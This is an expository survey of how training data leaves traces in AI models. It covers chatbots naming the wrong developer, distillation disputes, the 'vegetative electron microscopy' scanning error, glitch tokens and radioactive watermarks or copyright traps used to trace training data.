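In the first systematic study, Li and colleagues collected questions about identity from the web, had a language model reword them, and put the resulting 77 questions to 27 models. They also questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven models (26%) gave at least one confused answer.

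That figure is a share of models, not of answers. Li and colleagues stopped testing a model as soon as it made a mistake, so a model that gets only 1% of such questions wrong would have a 54% chance of counting as confused. Their definition of confusion also includes false claims about a model's abilities or purpose, which need not name another company. Mistakes about who created the model were the most common kind, at 63%.

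*Just Ask* (2026) found nearly the same share in newer models, with 11 of 41 naming the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which looks invented rather than copied. The two studies used different models and questions, so the similar shares do not show that the problem stayed constant.

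In *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), a language model sent 16 others a question about their identity hidden inside another task. If the answer was evasive, it sent up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. It had 90 or 120 conversations with each model, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows how often some of the models directly claimed a false identity.

| Model | Conversations with a false claim |
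|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast had rates near zero. When Krishna and Jain also counted guesses and indirect claims, the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 rose to 96%.

Krishna and Jain designed the questions to provoke mistakes and expected the models to do well on direct questions, so these rates do not represent everyday use. The large drops between versions of Qwen and Kimi suggest that developers can fix much of the problem quickly. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused the drops, but have not confirmed this.

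Models that reason before answering may also identify themselves more accurately. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes 320 trials with four such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models named the right model family in 314 trials, but none gave its exact version. One OpenAI model called itself Claude Instant. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason first, gave less certain answers about their identity. All of these models come from companies whose names are common in web text, so the result may not apply to a new company's model.

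### Testing for a copied model

Users who see a chatbot name a competitor often suspect that the company has put its own name on someone else's model. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the confused models and the models they had named the same questions. They then counted how often the answers used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between the results:

d = √( Σ (p_i − q_i)² )

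Here p_i and q_i are the frequencies of one part of speech in the two models' answers. Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, as expected for closely related models. Some models from different companies, including DeepSeek's and Yi-34B, also looked similar at first but differed clearly on other sets of questions. Li and colleagues concluded that the models that gave false names were separate models and that the names were hallucinations.

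The test is reasonable evidence against simple relabeling, but it cannot rule out distillation. A student model trained on a few thousand of a teacher model's answers can learn the teacher's name and still use nouns and verbs in its own proportions. Li and colleagues also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith. "Hallucination" is misleading for most of these cases, because the model is repeating a sentence that was true when another chatbot wrote it.

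### When the name may be correct

A chatbot that names another company may also be correct. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some people who used its models through programming tools. Both companies allegedly saved such exchanges for training. If this is right, some users who thought Kimi or DeepSeek had misidentified itself were talking to Claude.

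China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating the allegation. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, relays a report by The Information that the regulator questioned executives from several companies before focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The regulator appears concerned that the two companies may have exposed their users' data to a foreign company.

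Developers can also build openly on each other's work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers who base products on Chinese open models. Such a product may name the original model's developer as its maker. In *Just Ask*, ByteDance's UI-TARS named Alibaba Cloud, which would make sense if ByteDance had started from one of Alibaba's open models.

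### What a false name is evidence of

If nobody has swapped the model or put the name in its instructions, a chatbot's consistent claim to be ChatGPT is good evidence that its training data contained text by or about ChatGPT. The claim is little evidence of how much such text there was, because the chatbot's answer depends on the text's relative share rather than the total amount.

It is also weak evidence of distillation. The odds that a developer distilled a particular model change according to

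odds after the claim = odds before × p(claim | distilled) ÷ p(claim | not distilled)

A chatbot's claim to be another company's model is stronger evidence of distillation when that model is less famous, because the chatbot is less likely to have picked up the name from web text. As an invented example, suppose the odds of distillation are even at first, and that a new chatbot would call itself ChatGPT 80% of the time if its developer had distilled ChatGPT and 60% of the time otherwise, because the web has so much ChatGPT text. The claim then raises the probability of distillation from 50% to only 57%. If the new chatbot instead named a model that web pages rarely quote, the figures might be 40% and 2%, and the claim would raise the probability to 95%.

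The US government's accusations rest on other evidence. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. CyberScoop describes millions of requests spread across different accounts and platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which made an earlier accusation, reports that the company used data about the requests to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Such records can show who collected the answers, which a chatbot's own statements cannot, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

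Chinese officials had responded to similar complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. As AsiaOne notes, distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

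The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Counting how often Chinese chatbots say they are ChatGPT cannot settle this disagreement.

A model's writing style may reveal more about its training data than its claims about who made it. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to identify the company behind each text. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

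A detector may name a famous company when it does not recognize a new model, so Desai and colleagues examined the reasons the detectors gave. The detectors cited traits of Claude, such as its dry wit, far more often for Kimi K3's texts than for those of earlier Kimi models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift. These results support the distillation account for Kimi K3, but texts alone cannot show how Moonshot obtained its training data.

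Chatbots can also make fewer false claims about their identity from one version to the next while their style becomes harder to recognize. In Krishna and Jain's test, Kimi K2.5 often claimed a false identity, yet the best detector attributed 93% of its texts to Moonshot. False claims fell to 11% with K2.6, but the detector attributed only 77% of its texts to Moonshot.

A developer may still be distilling other models even when its chatbot gives the correct name. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, false claims fell from 74% to 14% between two versions while the distillation continued. Besides style, a distilled model may inherit hidden statistical marks unrelated to the name it gives.

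### Filtering, identity training and system prompts

Developers can search the training data for competitors' names. Deleting every page that mentions ChatGPT would remove a lot of useful text, so a filter should look for statements in which a chatbot describes itself. This filter will still miss unusual wordings, translations, and refusals that refer only to "my guidelines". Li and colleagues recommend removing conflicting statements about identity from training data, but did not test this.

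Filtering works much better when combined with examples of the right answer. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million exchanges with a teacher model, and in 1,000 of them the teacher answers a question about its identity with its own name. If the developer adds 200 examples with the right name, the teacher's name is still the answer in 1,000 of 1,200 identity examples, or 83%. If the developer also removes 99% of the teacher's answers, its name is the answer in only 10 of 210, or about 5%. Without filtering, the developer would need to add 20,000 correct examples to reach the same percentage.

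Spark shows that identity training can work. When Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every question about its identity with the same correct introduction. They also point out that none of the four fine-tuned models in their sample was confused. However, all four were versions of Llama 2, and if each had a 26% chance of being confused, the overall rate, all four would still pass 30% of the time.

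The training may cover only the questions that developers expect. In the same study, models rarely gave the wrong name when asked who they were, but often made mistakes about who had created them. Li and colleagues think developers had fixed the most publicized errors. Likewise, a model trained only on direct questions in English may still give the old answer to indirect questions or questions in Chinese. Krishna and Jain's results show that the gap between direct and indirect questions can be large.

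A system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts before every conversation, can supply the name without any training, because the model can copy it from the prompt. This doesn't help when someone else runs the model without those instructions, as often happens with open models. For some questions, Krishna and Jain used only the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so the rates they found may be higher than those in the companies' own apps.

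The writer of a system prompt can also give the chatbot any name, so a screenshot of a chatbot claiming to be ChatGPT is hard to interpret unless the poster also shows the instructions the model received.

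## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a scanning error that became a term

A meaningless technical term is harder to notice than a chatbot naming the wrong company as its maker. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several scientific journals before a chemist questioned it in 2022. Some language models have also learned it, probably from badly scanned pages.

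### Two columns and one dot

In bacteriology, "vegetative" describes a cell that is growing, in contrast to a dormant spore. Electron microscopy is a standard technique that makes images with a beam of electrons. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitized them read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" from one column of text to "electron" from another. In an article from 1959, "vegetative cell wall" appears in the left column directly opposite "by means of electron microscopy" in the right.

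The phrase probably has a second source, a mistranslation from Persian. It appears in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where the intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a very common method in which the beam sweeps across a sample. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so several translators could have made the mistake independently.

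### The first sightings

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus" pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that it appeared in a Springer Nature journal, in a paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for scientific fraud, searched Google Scholar and found several more papers containing it, most with authors from Iran.

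Magazinov also found the 1959 article and proposed the explanation about the columns. He suspected that a language model had picked up the phrase and produced text containing it, and that this text was then plagiarized in other papers. Snoswell and colleagues reported that Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025 and that the phrase had become more frequent in the 2020s.

### The completion test

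To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave each model snippets of the 1950s articles and checked whether it continued them with the false term or with something sensible. A model that was not trained on the faulty scans is unlikely to produce the false term.

GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model, did not produce "vegetative electron microscopy" when completing text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did so consistently, and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. In an example from GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

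The change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests when the phrase entered the training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that the researchers could link the phrase to Common Crawl because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists that archive as a source. GPT-2 was trained only on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Common Crawl is therefore the most likely source, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-3's training data also included books, and the model has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it can memorize rarer text.

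The result supports the part of Magazinov's theory about models learning the phrase. It doesn't show that any of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model, although Freethink describes it as seemingly proving the theory. The two Iranian papers appeared before GPT-3, and a translation error could explain many of the later ones too.

The prompts also came from the articles where the error began, much as Getty's test prompts came from its own captions. They can show that a model memorized a faulty scan, but not that it would use the term in a new text. Suppose the training data mentions scanning electron microscopy a million times and vegetative electron microscopy 22 times. A model that matched these frequencies would write the false term about once in 45,000 mentions, and at a temperature of 0 it would always choose "scanning" unless the context favored the error. A better test of Magazinov's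 theory would be to have models write or translate descriptions of laboratory methods, including Persian ones with the misplaced dot, and to count how often the term appears.

There seems to be no published retest on models from 2026. The training data of newer models probably also includes articles that explain the mistake, so these models may identify the term as nonsense when asked about it but still produce it when completing the 1959 text.

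### What the publishers did

Publishers disagreed about whether the phrase was a mistake. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, but the phrase was at most a small part of the reason. The retraction notice lists compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases" among the problems the publisher found in a group of articles. The paper also matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship.

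The publisher MDPI corrected another paper by replacing "vegetative" with "scanning". This fits the explanation that the term came from a mistranslation, because "scanning" is probably what its authors meant.

When a 2024 paper about cellulose from agricultural waste used the phrase, Elsevier at first defended it. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that the cellulose was made by bacteria and was not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

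### Why cleaning the data misses it

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is too short for deduplication to catch and too fluent for a quality filter, like the stock phrases that rewriting adds to web text. "Vegetative" is a real scientific word, and "electron microscopy" often follows an adjective, so recognizing the error takes some knowledge of microscopy.

A developer who knows about the phrase can search for it, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a simple keyword filter would also delete articles that explain the error. Automatically changing "vegetative" to "scanning" would probably restore the intended meaning of the Iranian papers, but it would put a false statement into the 1950s articles, which need their columns separated instead. Rescanning those two articles would fix the original error, but not the copies in old web archives or the papers that use the phrase.

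The completion test can detect only errors that researchers already know to look for, so the number of similar terms in training data is unknown.

### When published errors become training data

Every new paper with the phrase can become training data for later models. Freethink quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who expects more such problems as datasets include more text written by language models.

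But this loop doesn't necessarily make an error more common. Suppose models write a third of all new papers and use the phrase as often as it occurs in their training data, while human authors never use it. The phrase would then be a third as common in the new papers as in the old ones. Copying at the same rate slows an error's disappearance, but the error spreads only if models use it more often than it occurs in their data or if people adopt it.

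People may well adopt "vegetative electron microscopy", because they judge a term partly by whether others have used it. An author who searches for the phrase finds 22 papers, and that number can rise even while the phrase's share of the literature falls. Elsevier's explanation shows how easily an expert can find a meaning for a term already in print.

Paraphrasing software has put many other meaningless terms into scientific papers. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes how paper mills, companies that sell fake papers, copy existing articles and run them through such software to hide the plagiarism. The software replaces technical terms with loose synonyms, so "natural language processing" becomes "herbal language processing". Paraphrasing, rather than a flaw in a model's training data, produces these "tortured phrases", but they become artifacts in the training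 data of any model that later trains on the papers.

Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings after someone flagged tortured phrases such as "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, searches for such phrases and now for "vegetative electron microscopy" too.

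*The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen also appear in the academic literature. A screening program can't simply reject such names, because real scientists may have them.

### Glitch tokens

Stray text can also leave a language model unable to reproduce a particular string. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe how they came across such strings while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Several of the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings were strange. When asked to repeat these tokens, GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave evasive answers, different words or even insults.

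The cause lies in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. Any string that is frequent in the tokenizer's data can therefore get its own token.

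Readers of the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, traced several of the names in its comments section to a Reddit forum where people count upward, one number per comment. The forum's most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their names appeared often enough to become tokens. Readers of the post suggested that a filter then removed these nearly empty comments from the model's own training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the same mismatch between tokenizer and training data in various models.

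Under the mixture formula, a token that never occurs in the training data has a share of zero, so the best possible model gives it a probability of zero. Because the model never reads the token during training, it also learns no useful embedding for it. GPT-3 fails to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" because it has learned almost nothing about that token, whereas it completes the 1959 article with a false term that it has learned.

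### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarizes a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that spam, pornography and gambling had polluted GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. The experts classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 with adult content. Several later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the same vocabulary.

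Zhang and colleagues then asked models to explain or repeat polluted and normal tokens. The table shows how often some of them succeeded.

| Model | Explains normal | Explains polluted | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

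GPT-4 Turbo has an older vocabulary without polluted tokens, so it splits the same phrases into shorter tokens. It scored perfectly when asked to repeat them, which suggests that the phrases themselves are not the difficulty.

These tokens are more familiar to the models than "SolidGoldMagikarp" was to GPT-3. GPT-4o repeats more than half of them correctly, and when it fails, it tends to produce other spam phrases. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases appeared together in the data for GPT-4o's first stage of training but not in the data for later stages. They illustrate this with a Chinese news page from a public dataset, which has normal text in the middle and spam at both ends, including one gambling phrase that appears 67 times. If they are right, the failure is partly an ordinary artifact, because the model has learned which spam phrases go together. But one page from another dataset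 is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

They also used the vocabulary to estimate how much spam GPT-4o trained on. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings first, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates roughly how common it was. From the position of one adult film actress's name, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. However, this estimate is for the data used to build the tokenizer. If OpenAI filtered out the spam before training the model, as may have happened with the Reddit names, these pages would make up a smaller share of the model's training data.

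### Repairing a token

Glitch tokens remain common in open models from 2026, at least by a broad definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat and spell every token in their vocabularies and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 12% to 20% of the tokens. Many failures probably have little to do with missing training data, since the models failed only the counting task on 15% to 29% of these tokens. In one example with practical consequences, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but took "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts.

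Tang and colleagues repair a glitch token by replacing it with shorter tokens that spell the same text, using whichever split worked best in tests. They make the replacement after tokenization because removing the token from the tokenizer would cause new errors. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens from shorter ones, so without "rastructure", for example, Qwen's tokenizer can no longer form "Infrastructure". The repair fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and left the normal ones unchanged.

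Splitting tokens would not help with "vegetative electron microscopy", because the model can already process and generate every word in it. A correction has to change what the model has learned about the phrase.

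## Marks placed in training data on purpose

Researchers who mark training data on purpose know exactly how much of it they marked, so their experiments can show how often a mark must occur before a model reproduces it. By contrast, outsiders do not know how often "vegetative electron microscopy" occurred in GPT-3's training data, and the claim that half of one Stability dataset had watermarks comes from a remark in a chat. Most researchers who place such marks want a way to prove that a developer trained on someone's work. They hide a watermark in pictures or text, or an invented sentence in a book, and they call a mark "radioactive" if traces of it carry over into a model trained on the marked data.

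### Fingerprints in training pictures

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, trained two neural networks together. The first hides a string of 100 bits in a picture, and the second reads it back. The training penalizes misread bits and visible changes to the picture. Yu and colleagues then hid the same string in every picture of a training set and trained several GANs on it in the usual way.

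The second network could also read the string from the generated pictures. It got 98% or 99% of the bits right for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and 93% in the worst case. Guessing would give 50%, and the chance of guessing at least 75 of the 100 bits correctly is about 3 in 10 million. The marks hardly affected the quality of the generated pictures.

Two older programs for hiding messages in pictures failed this test, with 51% and 53% of the bits correct. Yu and colleagues think that only patterns made by neural networks transfer well to other neural networks. A more important reason may be that the older programs change each picture differently, which leaves no common pattern to learn.

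### How the marked share affects the output

Yu and colleagues marked every training picture, so their results don't show what happens when only some are marked. Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models*, varied the marked share from 0% to 100%. They hid a small picture in the fine detail of each photograph they marked, then used a network to try to extract it from the generated pictures. They counted an output as marked if the extracted picture resembled the hidden one more closely than anything extracted from a large set of unmarked photographs.

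The table shows the share of generated pictures that counted as marked. The first three models were trained from scratch, and the last two are Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures.

| Model | 1% marked | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, no prompts | 1.2% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 36.2% | 72.5% | 100% |
| ImageNet, no prompts | 0.4% | 5.2% | 14.7% | 30.8% | 56.4% | 100% |
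| ImageNet, with guidance | 0.6% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 20.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, all weights trained | 0.7% | 7.0% | 16.3% | 30.7% | 69.7% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, adapter | 0% | 1.7% | 14.3% | 28.7% | 59.3% | 100% |

Under the mixture formula, the share of marked pictures should be the same in the output as in the training data, and the model with guidance comes closest to this. Guidance should not affect the share if the marked pictures were spread evenly over ImageNet's classes.

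When 10% or 20% of the training pictures were marked, the portrait model produced nearly twice as many marked pictures as the formula predicts. The detector may be part of the reason. Its threshold is only slightly above the highest score of any clean photograph, so a faint trace of the mark is enough for a picture to count as marked. If the model sometimes blends marked and clean detail, the detector would count too many of its pictures as marked.

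The results show no minimum share below which the mark disappears. With 1% of the portraits marked, about 120 of 10,000 generated pictures had the mark, compared with none from the model trained on clean portraits. If the training set had 50,000 portraits, as in other tests in the paper, 500 marked ones were enough. The adapter's 0% result is weaker evidence of a threshold, because Liu and colleagues generated only 300 pictures with each version of Stable Diffusion.

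The paper's claim of reliable detection at 1% needs some qualification. Its formal test for whether a model trained on marked pictures requires the output rate to exceed the rate for clean pictures by more than five percentage points, so a rate of 1.2% cannot pass. The 120 marked pictures would still be good evidence under a less strict test.

The distribution of the marked pictures matters as well as their number. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* describes a test in which only some pictures of a single class were marked. As expected from conditioning, the signal in the generated pictures was much weaker than in a test where whole classes were marked and the overall share of marked pictures was similar.

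A diffusion model can also learn a mark long before it learns the content. *DiffusionShield* (2023) describes a model trained on small bird pictures that contained hidden marks. After 20,000 training steps, a detector recognized the marks in the generated pictures with 94% accuracy, although nothing in the pictures looked like a bird. The model produced good pictures of birds only at about 60,000 steps.

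### A comparison of four marking methods

The results depend heavily on the type of mark. Wang, Sun and colleagues compared four watermarking methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025, CVPR 2026 Findings). They fine-tuned the model on ten pictures at a time, as hobbyists do to teach a model a particular face or style.

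With all ten pictures marked, DiffusionShield's detection accuracy was between 96% and 100%. Another method, SIREN, stayed between 50% and 58%, little better than guessing. DIAGNOSIS, which slightly warps each picture, ranged from 18% to 98% depending on the pictures and the type of fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also tried marking only 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the ten pictures. DiffusionShield's accuracy stayed near 100%, which would mean that a few marked pictures could put the mark on almost all of the output. However, the paper gives no detection results for models fine-tuned on clean pictures, so we can't tell how often this detector finds a mark that isn't there. The results for DIAGNOSIS are erratic. In one setup, its accuracy was 80% with four marked pictures, 34% with six and 52% with eight. Ten pictures are too few to measure how the output depends on the marked share.

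For the fourth method, WatermarkDM, the mark did not carry over from partly marked data according to the text, but the table shows accuracies of about 80% to 100%. A check on the newer SDXL showed similar overall trends but can't resolve this contradiction.

### Marks that survive compression

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, turns each picture into a smaller set of numbers called a latent. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from these latents rather than from pixels. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found that this process can erase a mark. They had one model generate marked pictures, trained a second model on them and looked for the mark in the second model's output. They set their detectors to raise a false alarm on 1% of clean pictures,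 so a detection rate of 1% means that the mark is gone.

When both models worked on pixels, the detector found the mark in 82% of the second model's pictures, almost the same rate as for the first model. When both were versions of Stable Diffusion, the rate for three other marks fell from 100% to 1%. Even fine-tuning the second model on a single marked picture 800 times did not transfer these marks.

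Meintz and colleagues give two reasons why marks placed in training images may not appear in a model's output. The autoencoder removes some marks as unimportant fine detail when it compresses the images into latents. Other marks survive compression but are lost while the model learns to remove noise from the latents. A large visible mark like Getty's logo survives both steps.

Liu and colleagues tested a method credited to "Yu et al.", apparently the fingerprints described above, on ten Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on data in which 25% of the pictures were marked. The method identified none of the models, and the autoencoder may also explain this failure. Liu and colleagues' own mark did carry over, perhaps because they had trained its extractor to handle the autoencoder's changes to a picture.

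Later marks also survive in latent diffusion models. *BitMark* (2025) reports a detection score of 96.9 out of 100 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 after fine-tuning on marked pictures from another model. Its mark slightly changes every part of a picture, including the larger features that compression preserves. *SERUM* (2026) reports detecting its mark in 77% of pictures from a fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 97% of those from SANA, another image generator. The rate was 52% when only an adapter was trained. *HMARK* (2025) argues that marks in a picture's meaningful features should carry over well because diffusion models learn to imitate those features. The failures that Meintz and colleagues found therefore apply to particular marks, not to latent diffusion in general.

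### How a text watermark works

Text has no fine detail in which to hide a pattern, so a common text watermark changes how often the language model picks certain tokens. Before each new token, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to choose a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list". It then makes the tokens on this list more likely:

new odds of a green token = e^δ × old odds

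*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary and sets δ to 3, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by 20. A 25% chance of a green token becomes 87%. The watermark changes little where only one word makes sense, so the text remains readable.

The green list depends on the two preceding tokens, and the lists for different pairs are unrelated. A second model trained on the text doesn't have the key and cannot learn the rule, but it learns which tokens tend to follow the pairs it encounters. Because green tokens follow those pairs unusually often, the model picks up a slight preference for green tokens after them, but not after pairs it hasn't seen.

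### Testing a model for an inherited watermark

Sander and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to generate 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers and 100,000 unwatermarked ones. They mixed the two sets in different proportions and fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on each mixture.

To look for the watermark, they counted how many of N tokens chosen by the fine-tuned model were green. A model that has never trained on the watermarked text should pick green tokens at the rate γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. If it picks S of them, the excess in standard deviations is

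z = (S − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

With N = 225,000 and γ = 25%, one standard deviation is 0.09 percentage points. A green share of 25.4%, a bias too small for any reader to notice, would then occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

The formula assumes the tokens are independent, so the researchers counted each combination of a token and its two predecessors only once. They also left out combinations the model could have copied from a watermarked prompt. Without these precautions, the test detected a watermark in models that had never been trained on watermarked text.

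Detection works best if the tester can run the model directly, feed it watermarked text, and check at every position whether the model's most likely token is green. Otherwise, the tester has to prompt the model and score its answers. Having the exact text that the developer may have used also helps. The table shows the smallest watermarked share of the fine-tuning data that the test detected with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000.

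| | Tester can run the model | Tester sees only its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tester has the training text | 1% | 1% |
| Tester has only similar text | 5% | 10% |

The researchers tested only 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%, so the true limits may be lower. In the first row, even 1% gave extremely strong evidence. That was about 1,000 instructions, which the model trained on three times.

The signal was stronger when the same token combinations were repeated more often. When the green list depended on only one preceding token, the probability of a false alarm was around 10^−44. With two preceding tokens it was 10^−10. With four it was about 4%, which is no real evidence, even though all of the training text was watermarked. Longer combinations rarely recur, so the model has little chance to learn what follows them.

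### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to help them recognize copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, did something similar with books. They generated nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each into a different book up to 1,000 times. The books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Training covered the books twice, so 1,000 insertions meant 2,000 exposures.

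Meeus and colleagues then compared how well CroissantLLM and another language model predicted each passage. If CroissantLLM did unusually well, it had probably trained on the passage. The table shows how often this test would rank a real trap above a similar passage that was not in the training data; guessing would give 0.5.

| Length of trap | 1 insertion | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
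| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The test could reasonably detect only the longest traps with the most copies, and even then it would rank one pair in four in the wrong order, so an author would need several traps to make a convincing case. More surprising word sequences were easier to detect, with scores of about 0.8, against 0.65 for the most predictable ones. Repeating a genuine 50-token passage from a book 100 times had no measurable effect, so the use of nonsense text was not what made traps hard to detect.

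The test measures whether the model recognizes a trap, which requires much less learning than reproducing it. Yet Lee and colleagues' C4 model, which was about the same size as CroissantLLM, reproduced an advert that appeared only 571 times in its training data. That advert is a selected example, and C4 is far smaller than CroissantLLM's training data, so each copy made up a larger share of it. The number of repetitions therefore means little without the size of the dataset.

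A thousand copies of a nonsense passage, or trap, would ruin most books, but Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could spread the copies across many articles in text hidden from visitors. Deduplication may accidentally delete identical copies, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies traps whose copies differ slightly.

### From fine-tuning to full training runs

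Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to full training runs. In fine-tuning, the marked examples make up much of a small dataset and are the last thing the model learns. In a full training run, they would be a tiny part of the data, followed by billions of other tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for text-to-image models, which they only fine-tuned.

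For text, *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the objection. The researchers rewrote the questions of three standard tests to carry a watermark and trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They replaced the usual data with the watermarked questions in 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps, all within the first three quarters of training.

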